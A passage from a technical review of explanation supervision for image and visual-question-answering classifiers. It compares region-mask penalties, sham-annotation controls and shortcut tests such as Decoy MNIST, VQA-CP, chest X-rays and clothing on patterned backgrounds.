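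The perturbation loss also does not directly penalise reliance on the background. Its controls are other parts of the same object, or patches that lie at least 95% inside it, so training never changes the background while requiring the concept score to stay the same. Spatial grounding does cover the background, but in the bird experiment it changed the maps far more than the model's behaviour. A model could satisfy all three losses and still predict "black bill" partly from the forest path, as long as blurring the bill had a larger effect than blurring the wing.

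## Region penalties tested on planted shortcuts

Experimenters can test a region penalty by planting a shortcut. They add a cue that predicts the label in the training images but not in the test images. Because they know where the cue is, they can generate the masks with a program. They can also train the same network without the cue to measure how much the shortcut lowers accuracy and how much of that loss a penalty recovers.

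### Digits with a grey square

Ross and colleagues built a test of this kind, Decoy MNIST, that many later experiments reuse. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. Decoy MNIST adds a 4 by 4 grey square to a random corner of each image. In training, the brightness of the square is $255-25y$ for the digit $y$, so it runs from white for a zero to nearly black for a nine. In the test images the brightness is random, so a model that relied only on the square would get about 10% right.

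The network had two small hidden layers and scored 96% on ordinary MNIST. Trained on the images with squares, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, so it was using the digit as well as the square. It misread a 7 as a 3 in one test image because of the square's shade. Test accuracy returned to the 96% baseline when a mask marked the square in every training image and a penalty was applied to input gradients inside the mask.

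A second dataset, Iris-Cancer, contains measurements instead of images. Ross and colleagues joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, so each class contained one species of iris and one type of tumour. A network trained without the penalty scored 92% on average, but 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. After training with a penalty on the flower measurements, it scored almost the same with and without them. The dataset has only 100 examples, although the averages cover 350 random splits.

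In a third experiment, on images of 5 by 5 pixels, either of two rules separated the classes perfectly: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. The network learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and colleagues penalised the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

Masks also changed how much data the network needed on these images. With a penalty on everything except the corners, it reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. A penalty on the corners lowered accuracy when the training set was small, so forbidding an easy cue can increase the number of labels a model needs. The top-row rule may be harder to learn because the four corners can match in only 4 ways, while the three top-row pixels can all differ in 24.

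### Alternative models without masks

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cases where nobody knows which region to mask. They train an ordinary model, compute its input gradients on the training images, and mark the input values with the largest gradients, typically those at least 67% as large as the maximum. They then train a second model with a penalty for relying on those values. Each later model is penalized for relying on the values that any earlier model used. The procedure stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change, and a person who knows the subject chooses among the models.

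On the 5 by 5 images, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the baseline accuracy without any human annotation, but some later models used the decoy squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the later models did worse in training but better when the flower measurements were missing. The results were less clear on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy was unstable.

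The procedure worked on the digits because the network relied heavily on the square in the first round. If it had relied mainly on the digit, the second model would have had to avoid the digit. The procedure produces different models but doesn't show which one is right. In these experiments, the shifted test identified the better model, but a developer without such a test would have to rely on the expert's inspection.

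### Six methods on the same images

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on Decoy MNIST and on a harder version, Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which adds the same squares to small pictures of clothing in ten categories. Every training image had a mask. The mask covered the square for the penalties and counterexamples, and it covered the digit or garment for their variant of HINT, which rewards attribution in relevant regions. They used a small convolutional network and averaged each result over five runs.

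| Training | Digits, test | Clothing, training | Clothing, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without squares | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| Squares, no correction | 78.9% | 99.5% | 58.3% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.4% |
| RRR on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 96.6% | 87.6% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 89.8% | 76.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 99.1% | 87.7% |
| HINT variant | 96.6% | 99.0% | 58.2% |

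Every method recovered most of the lost accuracy on the digits, but the results differed more on the clothing. There, RRR, the original penalty on input gradients, recovered all of the lost accuracy, and RBR and counterexamples recovered nearly all of it. The Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP recovered less than two-thirds.

The last two probably did worse because their penalties also interfered with learning about the clothes. They reached only about 90% accuracy in training, while a network that had never seen a square reached 98.7%. For Grad-CAM, the coarse grid is a likely cause. If the network pools over 2 by 2 cells, as is usual, each cell in its last convolutional layer summarises a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the picture. A penalty on the cells near a corner would then cover part of the garment too.

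HINT did not improve accuracy on clothing. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the shortcut, which fits the theoretical point that a model can attend to the object and still use the square. But HINT raised accuracy by 17.7 points on the digits. It also raised accuracy on clothing by 21 points when the masks covered only half of the relevant region, which is hard to explain if rewards in general are the problem. The failure on clothing is therefore weak evidence against attribution alignment in general, especially since this variant sets a stricter target than the original HINT.

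Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty weight $\lambda$ on the shifted test, which favours the loss-based methods. RRR was the least sensitive to $\lambda$. RBR, HINT and CDEP sometimes collapsed during training and needed careful tuning. Ross and colleagues had also found that, for the input-gradient penalty, missing the recommended weight by a factor of ten made little difference, although a much larger weight reduced the model to guessing.

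The penalty on input gradients also worked in other experiments with these squares. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) reported an earlier test on images of clothing, where accuracy was 48% without correction, 85% with the penalty and 82% with one counterexample per training image. Using more counterexamples per image raised accuracy above 85%. On Decoy MNIST, Rieger and colleagues measured 60.1% accuracy without correction, 99.0% with RRR and 97.2% with their own method, CDEP.

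Even after correction, average accuracy can hide lower accuracy on some groups. In Ghitu and colleagues' version of the digit test, the input-gradient penalty raised average accuracy across groups from 63.9% to 92.2%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to only 85.4%.

### Incomplete and arbitrary masks

Real annotators make mistakes, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the comparison with two kinds of faulty mask. *Incomplete* masks covered half of the correct region. *Arbitrary* masks were small rectangles at the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the squares and the digit. Arbitrary masks contain no information about the shortcut, so they should not help a method that works by using the annotation. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to no correction.

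| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: incomplete | Digits: arbitrary | Clothing: correct | Clothing: incomplete | Clothing: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR on Grad-CAM | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
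| HINT variant | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |

Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete masks as nearly as good as correct ones. That holds for RRR and CDEP on the digits, but the Grad-CAM penalty lost about half of its gain there, and counterexamples lost most of theirs on both datasets. Counterexamples fail because the square has a single shade, so when half of it is erased, the other half still reveals the label.

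By the same reasoning, RRR should have failed too, because the network could have used the shade of the unmarked half. RRR probably succeeded because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. A filter that responds to one half of a grey square also responds to the other, so a penalty on half the square weakens the response to all of it. Marking only half might not be enough for a shortcut whose parts look different from one another.

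CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so nearly all of its improvement there came from something other than the location of the square. On clothing, arbitrary masks produced two-thirds of the gain. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails this sanity check. With empty masks, which mark nothing, CDEP gained 3.5 points on the digits and 6.0 on clothing, less than the variation between runs. The larger gains therefore seem to require a penalty on some region, even the wrong one.

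Arbitrary masks lowered RBR's accuracy by 22 points on the digits and 37 on clothing, and its results on the digits had a standard deviation of almost 40 points between runs. Friedrich and colleagues presume that training collapsed into random guessing. RRR and counterexamples came closest to the ideal on both datasets, with large gains from correct masks and little change from arbitrary ones.

Ghitu and colleagues tested other mask errors with R4, their method that penalises the largest gradient near each training image. They shrank, enlarged or shifted the masks, or moved them far from the shortcut. Shrinking had a minimal effect, in line with incomplete masks under RRR. Enlarging did the most harm because the larger masks also covered useful parts of the image. With these methods, an annotator unsure where a shortcut ends is therefore safer drawing the mask too small than too large.

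### How few masks are enough

The experiments above mostly used a mask for every training image, which takes a lot of work when people draw the masks instead of a program. Friedrich and colleagues therefore gave each method masks for random subsets of the images. Accuracy rose with the number of masks, but a small fraction of the full set gave most of the benefit. RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more. Counterexamples change only the training data, so when there are few, the original images still strongly favour the shortcut.

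The number of masks needed also depends on how they are spread across the batches of images used in training. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with two valid rules, switching the network to the other rule took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset. When masks are rare, many batches contain none. Once they made sure every batch included masked images, 50 masks were enough.

*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar result for a version of Decoy MNIST with a square in all four corners. The squares lowered test accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Further training with masks on 189 images, about 0.4% of the training set, raised accuracy to within 1.7 points of the original.

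These small numbers partly reflect how uniform the shortcut is. A grey square looks much the same in every image and appears in one of four places, so a few dozen masks cover almost all the variation, whereas they would cover much less of the variation in natural scenery. The smoothing that accompanies the penalty may also help, as Ghitu and colleagues' experiments with weight decay suggested.

Developers often discover a shortcut only after training. Friedrich and colleagues simulated this by training a network normally for 50 passes through the data, until it relied on the squares, and then switching on each correction. Of the six methods, all but CDEP and RBR recovered the lost accuracy. With RRR, accuracy fell sharply before it recovered, probably because the penalty was very large at first for a network that already used the squares. Retraining from scratch is therefore not always necessary,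 but a developer who stopped too early might wrongly conclude that the penalty had made the model worse.

### Each method cleans up its own map

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much attribution remained on the squares. Their "wrong reason" score is the percentage of the marked area where positive attribution exceeds the average over all test images. They computed it with three attribution methods: input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME hides different pieces of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each piece matters. It serves as an independent check because none of the training losses used it.

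On the digits, each penalty worked best on the attribution map it penalised. RRR reduced the input-gradient score from 23.1% to zero, but the Grad-CAM score only from 38.7% to 13.3%. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the Grad-CAM score to 1.5% and the input-gradient score to 11.9%. The LIME score started at 59.8% and stayed above 30% for every method. A developer who checked the RRR model only with input gradients would see no trace of the square, though LIME would still highlight about a third of it.

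Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tried penalising several attributions at once. ("XIL" stands for explanatory interactive machine learning, in which a person corrects a model's explanations.) The loss is the ordinary one plus a separately weighted penalty for each attribution method:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_i$$

They also checked with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. The digit scores were as follows.

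| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 59.8% | 78.9% |
| RRR | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 98.8% |
| RRR on Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 1.5% | 21.0% | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| RBR | 2.0% | 15.2% | 17.8% | 37.7% | 99.1% |
| RRR and Grad-CAM penalties | 0.0% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 29.6% | 98.1% |
| All three penalties | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 27.9% | 98.3% |

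Combining penalties gave low scores on every attribution method except LIME, which improved slightly. Accuracy did not improve, because RRR alone had already matched the network trained without squares. On clothing, all three penalties together scored 88.4%, compared with 89.4% for RRR alone. The extra penalties also add computation to training.

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting interpret the high scores on other attribution methods as a sign that the RRR model still relies on the wrong reasons. This is doubtful, at least for these images, because a random shade in the corner no longer measurably lowers the model's accuracy. Some of the remaining attribution may be an error of the attribution method. Scores for a network trained without squares would help to settle this, because any attribution to a square in such a network could not come from the planted shortcut.

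### Beyond the grey square

The decoy tests favour region penalties because the developer knows the shortcut before training begins, and the shortcut is a small square that never overlaps the object. A program that can draw a mask over each square could just as easily erase the square from the image, so the developer would hardly need the penalty.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested the six methods on a naturally occurring shortcut. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) collects photographs of skin lesions, and many of its benign images, but none of its malignant ones, contain coloured patches beside the lesion. On test images without patches, the uncorrected network scored 88.4%. None of the methods improved on this, and RBR fell to 80.3%. However, attribution on the patches often fell, most of all with the Grad-CAM penalty, which reduced the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to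 0.9%.

Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the corrections still improved the model's explanations. But this test could hardly have shown whether the models relied less on the patches, because none of its images had one. Without patches in the test set, the shortcut can't mislead the model about one image more than another, just as all the models in the two-feature example scored the same when the shortcut had a fixed value. A more revealing test would put patches beside malignant lesions. They also tested a set in which the benign images had patches, and every corrected model scored higher on it than on the set without patches. Unless those images were easier for some other reason, the models were still using the patches.

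The skin images also contained shortcuts that the masks did not cover. After training with RRR, a heatmap highlighted the dark corners in some photographs, which Friedrich and colleagues identify as a previously unknown shortcut. An annotator could then mark the corners as well, but the example illustrates how a model penalized for using one cue can still use another. In the same example, the heatmap of the model trained with HINT highlighted the lesion more reliably.

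Some shortcuts, such as an object's colour, cannot be marked without marking the object too. Rieger and colleagues gave each class of digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network and RRR both scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the colours were now matched to the wrong digits. CDEP, with its penalty on isolated pixels, reached 31.0%, still well short of the 97.2% it achieved when the shortcut was a square in the corner. Dembinsky and colleagues, who tested backgrounds and colour casts as well as planted squares, found that objectives acting on attributions raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average.

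## Sham annotations, and explanations that improve without the behaviour

An explanation loss gives the model the information in the annotations, but it also constrains training regardless of what they contain. Either effect could raise accuracy on a shifted test. A *sham annotation*, which is random or deliberately wrong, works like a placebo to separate the two effects. The arbitrary masks used by Friedrich and colleagues were sham annotations, and one method, CDEP, kept most of its gain with them. Researchers have disputed the same question for longer in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about an image.

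### Wrong regions, same accuracy

Much of the dispute concerns VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a dataset in which the common answers to similar questions differ between training and test. Among yes-or-no questions, for example, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in the test. A model that guesses from the wording of the question therefore does badly.

HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR) had both improved accuracy on this test. HINT trains a model to rank image regions as people do. SCR penalises a model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

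Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, trained both methods with sham annotations. In one version they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so the regions people found least useful became the most important. In another they assigned random scores once, and in a third they assigned new random scores on every pass through the data.

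| Regions marked as important | HINT, training | HINT, shifted test | SCR, training | SCR, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on each pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Models trained with each type of sham annotation scored within 0.3 points of those trained with relevant regions, and the differences were not statistically significant. On about 90% of the test questions, a model trained with relevant regions and one trained with shams were either both right or both wrong.

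The relevant annotations changed the explanations slightly. The rank correlation between HINT's region scores and the human ones rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with relevant annotations, and to about 0.05 with random ones. But this closer agreement did not improve accuracy. Even with relevant annotations, the region that most influenced a correct answer was outside the three most relevant regions 70% of the time.

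Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to *regularisation*, meaning anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The extra loss lowered training accuracy by 8 to 14 points. They argue that the model relied less on which answers were common in training, which helps on a test where those answers are usually wrong. On VQA v2, where the same answers are common in training and test, the same methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%.

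To test this account, they replaced the annotations with a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. With the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training set, the model scored 48.9% on the shifted test, about the same as with HINT or SCR.

The results by type of answer support their account. HINT with relevant regions raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 47.2% to 47.5% on questions with neither a yes-or-no answer nor a number. SCR's totals were nearly identical with relevant and random regions, but relevant regions gave 48.0% on these other questions and random ones 45.1%, while random regions did better on yes-or-no questions. The content of the annotations may therefore have helped a little on the harder questions. But the penalty without annotations scored 47.8% there, so the annotations offered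 almost no advantage over a much cheaper method.

### A test that rewards forgetting

VQA-CP makes such gains easy to obtain. The answer frequencies in its test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, as Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. They wrote a program that ignores the image and picks a random answer, favouring answers that were rare in training for questions with the same opening words. It scored 83% on yes-or-no questions and 49% on number questions, higher than the published methods they compared. It scored almost zero on all other questions.

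Most developers also chose their settings using the shifted test, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. This favours any setting that inverts the training frequencies. They usually checked ordinary performance by retraining the model on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so the check could not reveal the inversion.

Teney and colleagues raise another possible problem. The training questions with human attention maps have answer frequencies closer to those of the shifted test, so training further on those questions could improve test results even without the maps. The sham versions of HINT used the same questions and would share this advantage, so comparing HINT with them helps avoid wrongly crediting the attention maps.

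In a review of this literature on the Alignment Forum, Quintin guesses that random annotations work by limiting the size of the input gradients, which makes the model's output change more smoothly. Ghitu and colleagues found similar smoothing with older region penalties. Smoothing may contribute here too, but a penalty that lowers every answer's score did just as well without targeting the input gradients.

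### Objectives that do use the annotations

Ying and colleagues responded with VisFIS, which adds terms for sufficiency, uncertainty and attribution alignment, plus an attribution penalty, to the ordinary loss. They tested it on three datasets, each with separate validation data and a shifted test set, where the common answers differ from those in training. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact object masks, GQA contains photographs with questions generated from lists of the objects in them, and VQA-HAT contains photographs with human attention maps. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test sets.

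| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden, no annotations | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS beat the other methods on all three datasets, but with random annotations it did worse than training on labels alone. With real annotations, it also raised ordinary accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Forgetting the common answers would not explain that gain. VisFIS helped a stronger, pretrained model less, raising its accuracy on shifted CLEVR-XAI data from 73.8% to 74.8%.

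However, the comparison with random annotations exaggerates how much the content contributes, because random annotations do harm instead of having no effect. With fixed random regions, the sufficiency objective repeatedly trains the model to answer when the relevant object may be hidden. Ying and colleagues also randomised the annotations for one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Random regions for sufficiency reduced shifted accuracy from 43.8% to 36.7%, compared with 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. Random regions for the attribution penalty gave 44.2%, slightly better than the real ones, so these results give no evidence that this penalty benefited from correct regions.

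A fairer control for sufficiency hides a different random selection of regions each time. This raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 36.8% to 39.1%, while sufficiency with human annotations reached 40.9%. Random hiding therefore achieved more than half of the gain from sufficiency without human annotations.

Earlier work had attributed such gains to closer agreement between the model's explanations and human ones. Across the models that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between this agreement and accuracy was only 0.14. VisFIS's explanations agreed less with human ones than those of the model trained on labels alone, although its accuracy was 7 points higher.

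A relationship between plausibility and correctness did appear when they sorted about 4 million individual predictions by the fidelity of the explanation. They measured fidelity by checking whether the model kept its confidence when only the regions ranked as important remained, and lost it when those regions were removed. Among high-fidelity explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest plausibility to about 90% at the highest. Among low-fidelity ones, plausibility made almost no difference.

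Plausibility is therefore informative when there is independent evidence of fidelity. Ying and colleagues caution that the relationship need not be causal. An easy question, for example, might produce both a correct answer and a clear, human-like explanation.

They also tested whether measures of a model's behaviour on altered images, such as its accuracy when only the relevant region is visible, predict its performance under distribution shift. Across models, ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under shift, and adding these measures did not improve the prediction. They therefore do not recommend these measures as a substitute for testing on shifted data.

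### Annotations that point to missing objects

The weak results of earlier methods could also be due to bad annotations. The object detector that supplies these models with image regions often makes mistakes. If the detector misses a cow or mislabels it, a mark on the cow's location directs the model to the wrong information.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the detected objects included everything needed to answer the question in only 30% of their GQA training examples. The usual procedure marks any detected object that overlaps the right location. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only about 2.6 of them also had the right content.

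They corrected the training inputs by adding missing objects and fixing wrong names, then tested on questions for which the detector had found everything. With the original inputs, VisFIS raised shifted accuracy on these questions from 55.9% to 57.6%. With the corrected inputs, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 66.4% when the marks depended on location alone, and to 68.8% when they also depended on content. HINT slightly lowered accuracy with the original inputs but raised it by 1.6 points with the corrected ones.

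The comparison between the last two versions of VisFIS is good evidence that the content of the marks matters, because only their quality changed. Comparing more accurate marks with less accurate ones is also closer to the choice developers face than comparing right marks with wrong ones, as tests with sham annotations do. But the corrected inputs alone improved the model trained without VisFIS by 6.6 points, slightly more than VisFIS then added. The corrections also require a complete list of the objects in each training image, which is rarely available. On VQA-HAT, where the object lists are much sparser and the questions less explicit, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit.

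### Chest X-rays and misleading heatmaps

Radiologists can see roughly where the evidence for a diagnosis lies, so medical images seem well suited to region masks. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models that generalise better also have better heatmaps.

They began with 500 artificial training images containing one or two crosses and a small box. The model had to tell one cross from two, but in training the box was in the bottom left corner for one cross and the bottom right for two. The test images reversed this. They then built two harder datasets from chest X-rays:

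- In the *hospital* dataset, the model had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source of images and 10% from another, and the test reversed the proportions. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image.
- In the *view* dataset, the model had to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front, with the same 90% correlation and reversal. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around signs of pneumonia.

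They also made a version of each X-ray dataset without the shortcut, to see what the methods do when there is nothing to correct.

Two of the methods, RRR and GradMask, penalise input gradients outside the mask. Two others compare each image with a copy in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the two versions, while an adversarial method trains a second network to tell the representations apart and trains the first to make them indistinguishable. The control was an ordinary model trained only on the shuffled images and tested on complete ones.

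The table reports AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. "Overlap" compares the pixels in the mask with the same number of highest-scoring pixels in the input-gradient map, and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Training | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
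| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

A developer who chose between these models by their heatmaps would have rejected the one that performed best. On the hospital data, the control had the highest average AUC, although its overlap was slightly below that of ordinary training. On the view data, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell. Its overlap was also lower than that of ordinary training when measured with two other attribution methods, integrated gradients and occlusion. GradMask had the best overlap on the view data but did no better than guessing.

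On the artificial images, by contrast, overlap and AUC rose together across models. This may be because the artificial shortcut is a box in the corner, whereas a change of view alters the whole image, including the lungs, so a model can find that shortcut inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues also note that a network may learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it, so that the heatmap highlights the wrong area even though the network learned from the right one.

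Some methods that used masks reduced performance when there was no shortcut to correct. On the view data without the correlation, AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 with ActDiff and to 0.50 with shuffled images alone. The two gradient penalties left it almost unchanged.

The datasets were small, with 2,696 training images for the view experiment, and the shifts were large. The validation sets also had the reversed correlation, which helps a developer choose settings that work on the test set. RRR may have done poorly partly because the search for its weight stopped at 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. But the two values are not directly comparable, because the scale of the weight depends on how the loss is computed.

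### Clothes on patterned backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues separated the possible effects of explanation supervision more systematically. They pasted small pictures of clothing from ten categories onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a particular type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct category in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test, the shortcut was random, so it matched in 10% of images.

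They trained a convolutional network from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer on 20,000 images per dataset. They applied sufficiency, uncertainty, an attribution penalty and attribution alignment one at a time, then all together. They tested whether each method improved accuracy under distribution shift, reduced reliance on the shortcut, and made explanations more plausible and more faithful.

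Sufficiency, here meaning extra training on the garment against a plain background, raised accuracy on shifted images by up to 4.8 points on average. The methods that act on attributions raised it by at most 1.6 points. Gains were largest with squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and no method helped noticeably when the training images had no shortcut. Combining the objectives did not reliably preserve the gains from the best one, unlike in Ying and colleagues' results. Several methods lowered accuracy on images that still contained the training shortcut, which is expected if a model stops using a helpful cue.

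Reliance is accuracy on images that showed only the shortcut minus accuracy on images that showed only the garment. For the square, the ordinary convolutional network was more accurate on the shortcut alone than on the garment alone at every correlation. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the garment most consistently, and did so in the same settings where it improved accuracy, which suggests that the model had changed what it used. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone but also on the garment alone, so it may have just made the model worse at recognising both.

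Plausibility, measured as the share of attribution on the garment, rose by up to 14 points on average, and the attribution penalty and alignment improved it most. The improvement was clearest in gradient-based maps, like the one used in training, and was weaker and less consistent in methods that hide parts of the image, such as occlusion and LIME. Sufficiency, which changed behaviour most, improved plausibility only modestly.

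No objective consistently improved fidelity. The sufficiency objective often lowered it in the convolutional network. With strongly correlated backgrounds, it did so for all six explanation methods, even though accuracy and reliance had both improved.

Colour casts were the hardest to correct. The tint covers the garment as well as the background, so neither sufficiency nor the attribution losses can separate the tint from the garment.

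In theory, the uncertainty objective should have helped, because it removed the shortcut entirely in the linear example. But a deep network can learn a conditional rule, giving an uncertain prediction when the garment is missing and using the tint when it is present. A missing garment is easy to detect in the training images because a plain circle covers it. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for uncertainty being the least reliable objective.

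### How fidelity can fall as a model improves

To measure fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues erased parts of each image in order of attribution, once from the most important to the least and once in reverse. If the attribution ranks the parts correctly, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. With $n$ steps, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(B_i-A_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^{3}.$$

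$A_i$ is 1 if the model still makes its original prediction after step $i$ when the most important parts are removed first, and 0 otherwise. $B_i$ is the same for the reverse order. The weights $w_i$ are much larger for early steps than for late ones.

They explain the falling scores by arguing that training changed the attribution more than it changed the model. If an ordinary model relies on the coloured square and its map highlights the square, the map is faithful. After training, the map may highlight only the garment while the model still responds somewhat to the square. The map is then more plausible but less faithful, even though the model has improved.

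The score could also fall without any mismatch. Suppose each step erases 5% of the image. One model relies on a square that fits within the first step, and another recognises a garment that covers 20% of the image from any visible part of it. Both have perfectly ranked maps. When the most relevant regions are erased first, the first model loses its prediction after one step and the second after four. In the reverse order, both keep their predictions until the last step. The scores are about 5.5 and 2.9, respectively. Replacing a small shortcut with a larger object can therefore lower the score even though the explanation is equally accurate.

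### Why a trained explanation is weaker evidence

Without explanation supervision, a heatmap on the garment is some evidence that the model uses the garment, because nothing in training required the map to look that way. Attribution alignment adds that requirement. A model can satisfy the loss by relying on the garment or by altering its gradients while still relying on the shortcut, and both produce the same kind of map, so a reader can no longer tell from the map which one happened. Dembinsky and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it.

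Attribution losses can still change behaviour. Ross and colleagues' penalty restored accuracy on digits with planted squares, but the evidence for this came from the shifted test, since the penalty would have cleaned up the input-gradient map whether or not the model's behaviour changed. A sufficiency loss avoids part of this problem because it depends on predictions, so an attribution map computed afterwards is a more independent check.

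The clothing experiments also have limits. The images are small and artificial, the garment masks are exact, and the shifted test makes the shortcut random but never reverses it. The attribution losses used only input gradients, and the combined method had no joint search for the best weights. In the main results, Dembinsky and colleagues selected each loss's weight by accuracy on the shifted test, although an appendix describes tuning on the validation set. Choosing the best of five weights on the same images used for the final score can make even a useless method appear to gain a little, so an average improvement of 1.6 points could partly reflect this selection.

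They also did not train with sham masks. Performance did not improve on images without a shortcut, which is evidence against a general improvement in accuracy, but random masks might still have weakened the shortcuts in images that had them.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study of explanation supervision should include sham annotations that match the real ones in number, size and shape, with the same training images and amount of tuning. It also needs a model trained on labels alone, because a sham can be harmful, as random sufficiency was in VisFIS. Without that baseline, harm caused by the sham could be mistaken for a benefit of the real annotations.

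Another comparison should use a method that needs no annotations, such as weight decay, random hiding of regions or the penalty that Shrestha and colleagues devised. If that method performs equally well, the annotations may not be worth collecting, even if their content has some effect. Degrading the real annotations in stages would show how accurate they need to be.

Developers should choose all settings without using the final test set. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on ordinary and shifted data, instead of retraining it for the ordinary test, and repeating experiments with several random seeds when improvements are small. They also recommend using shifts of different kinds and strengths, so that a method can't succeed by inverting one known correlation. Shrestha and colleagues add that papers should report training accuracy alongside test accuracy, since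 a large drop in training accuracy may indicate that the model has only forgotten common answers.

To show that a model has stopped using a shortcut, experimenters need to change the shortcut and the core feature one at a time. Heatmaps can support the result if they come from a method whose output training did not optimise.

Quintin proposes a test of how easily training can mislead a given attribution method. Annotators mark every feature that could help with the task, and training then penalises attribution on all of them until almost none remains. A model that ignored those features could only guess. If the trained model's accuracy stays high, it is still using them in a way the attribution method fails to detect.

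## Comparisons on photographs and medical images

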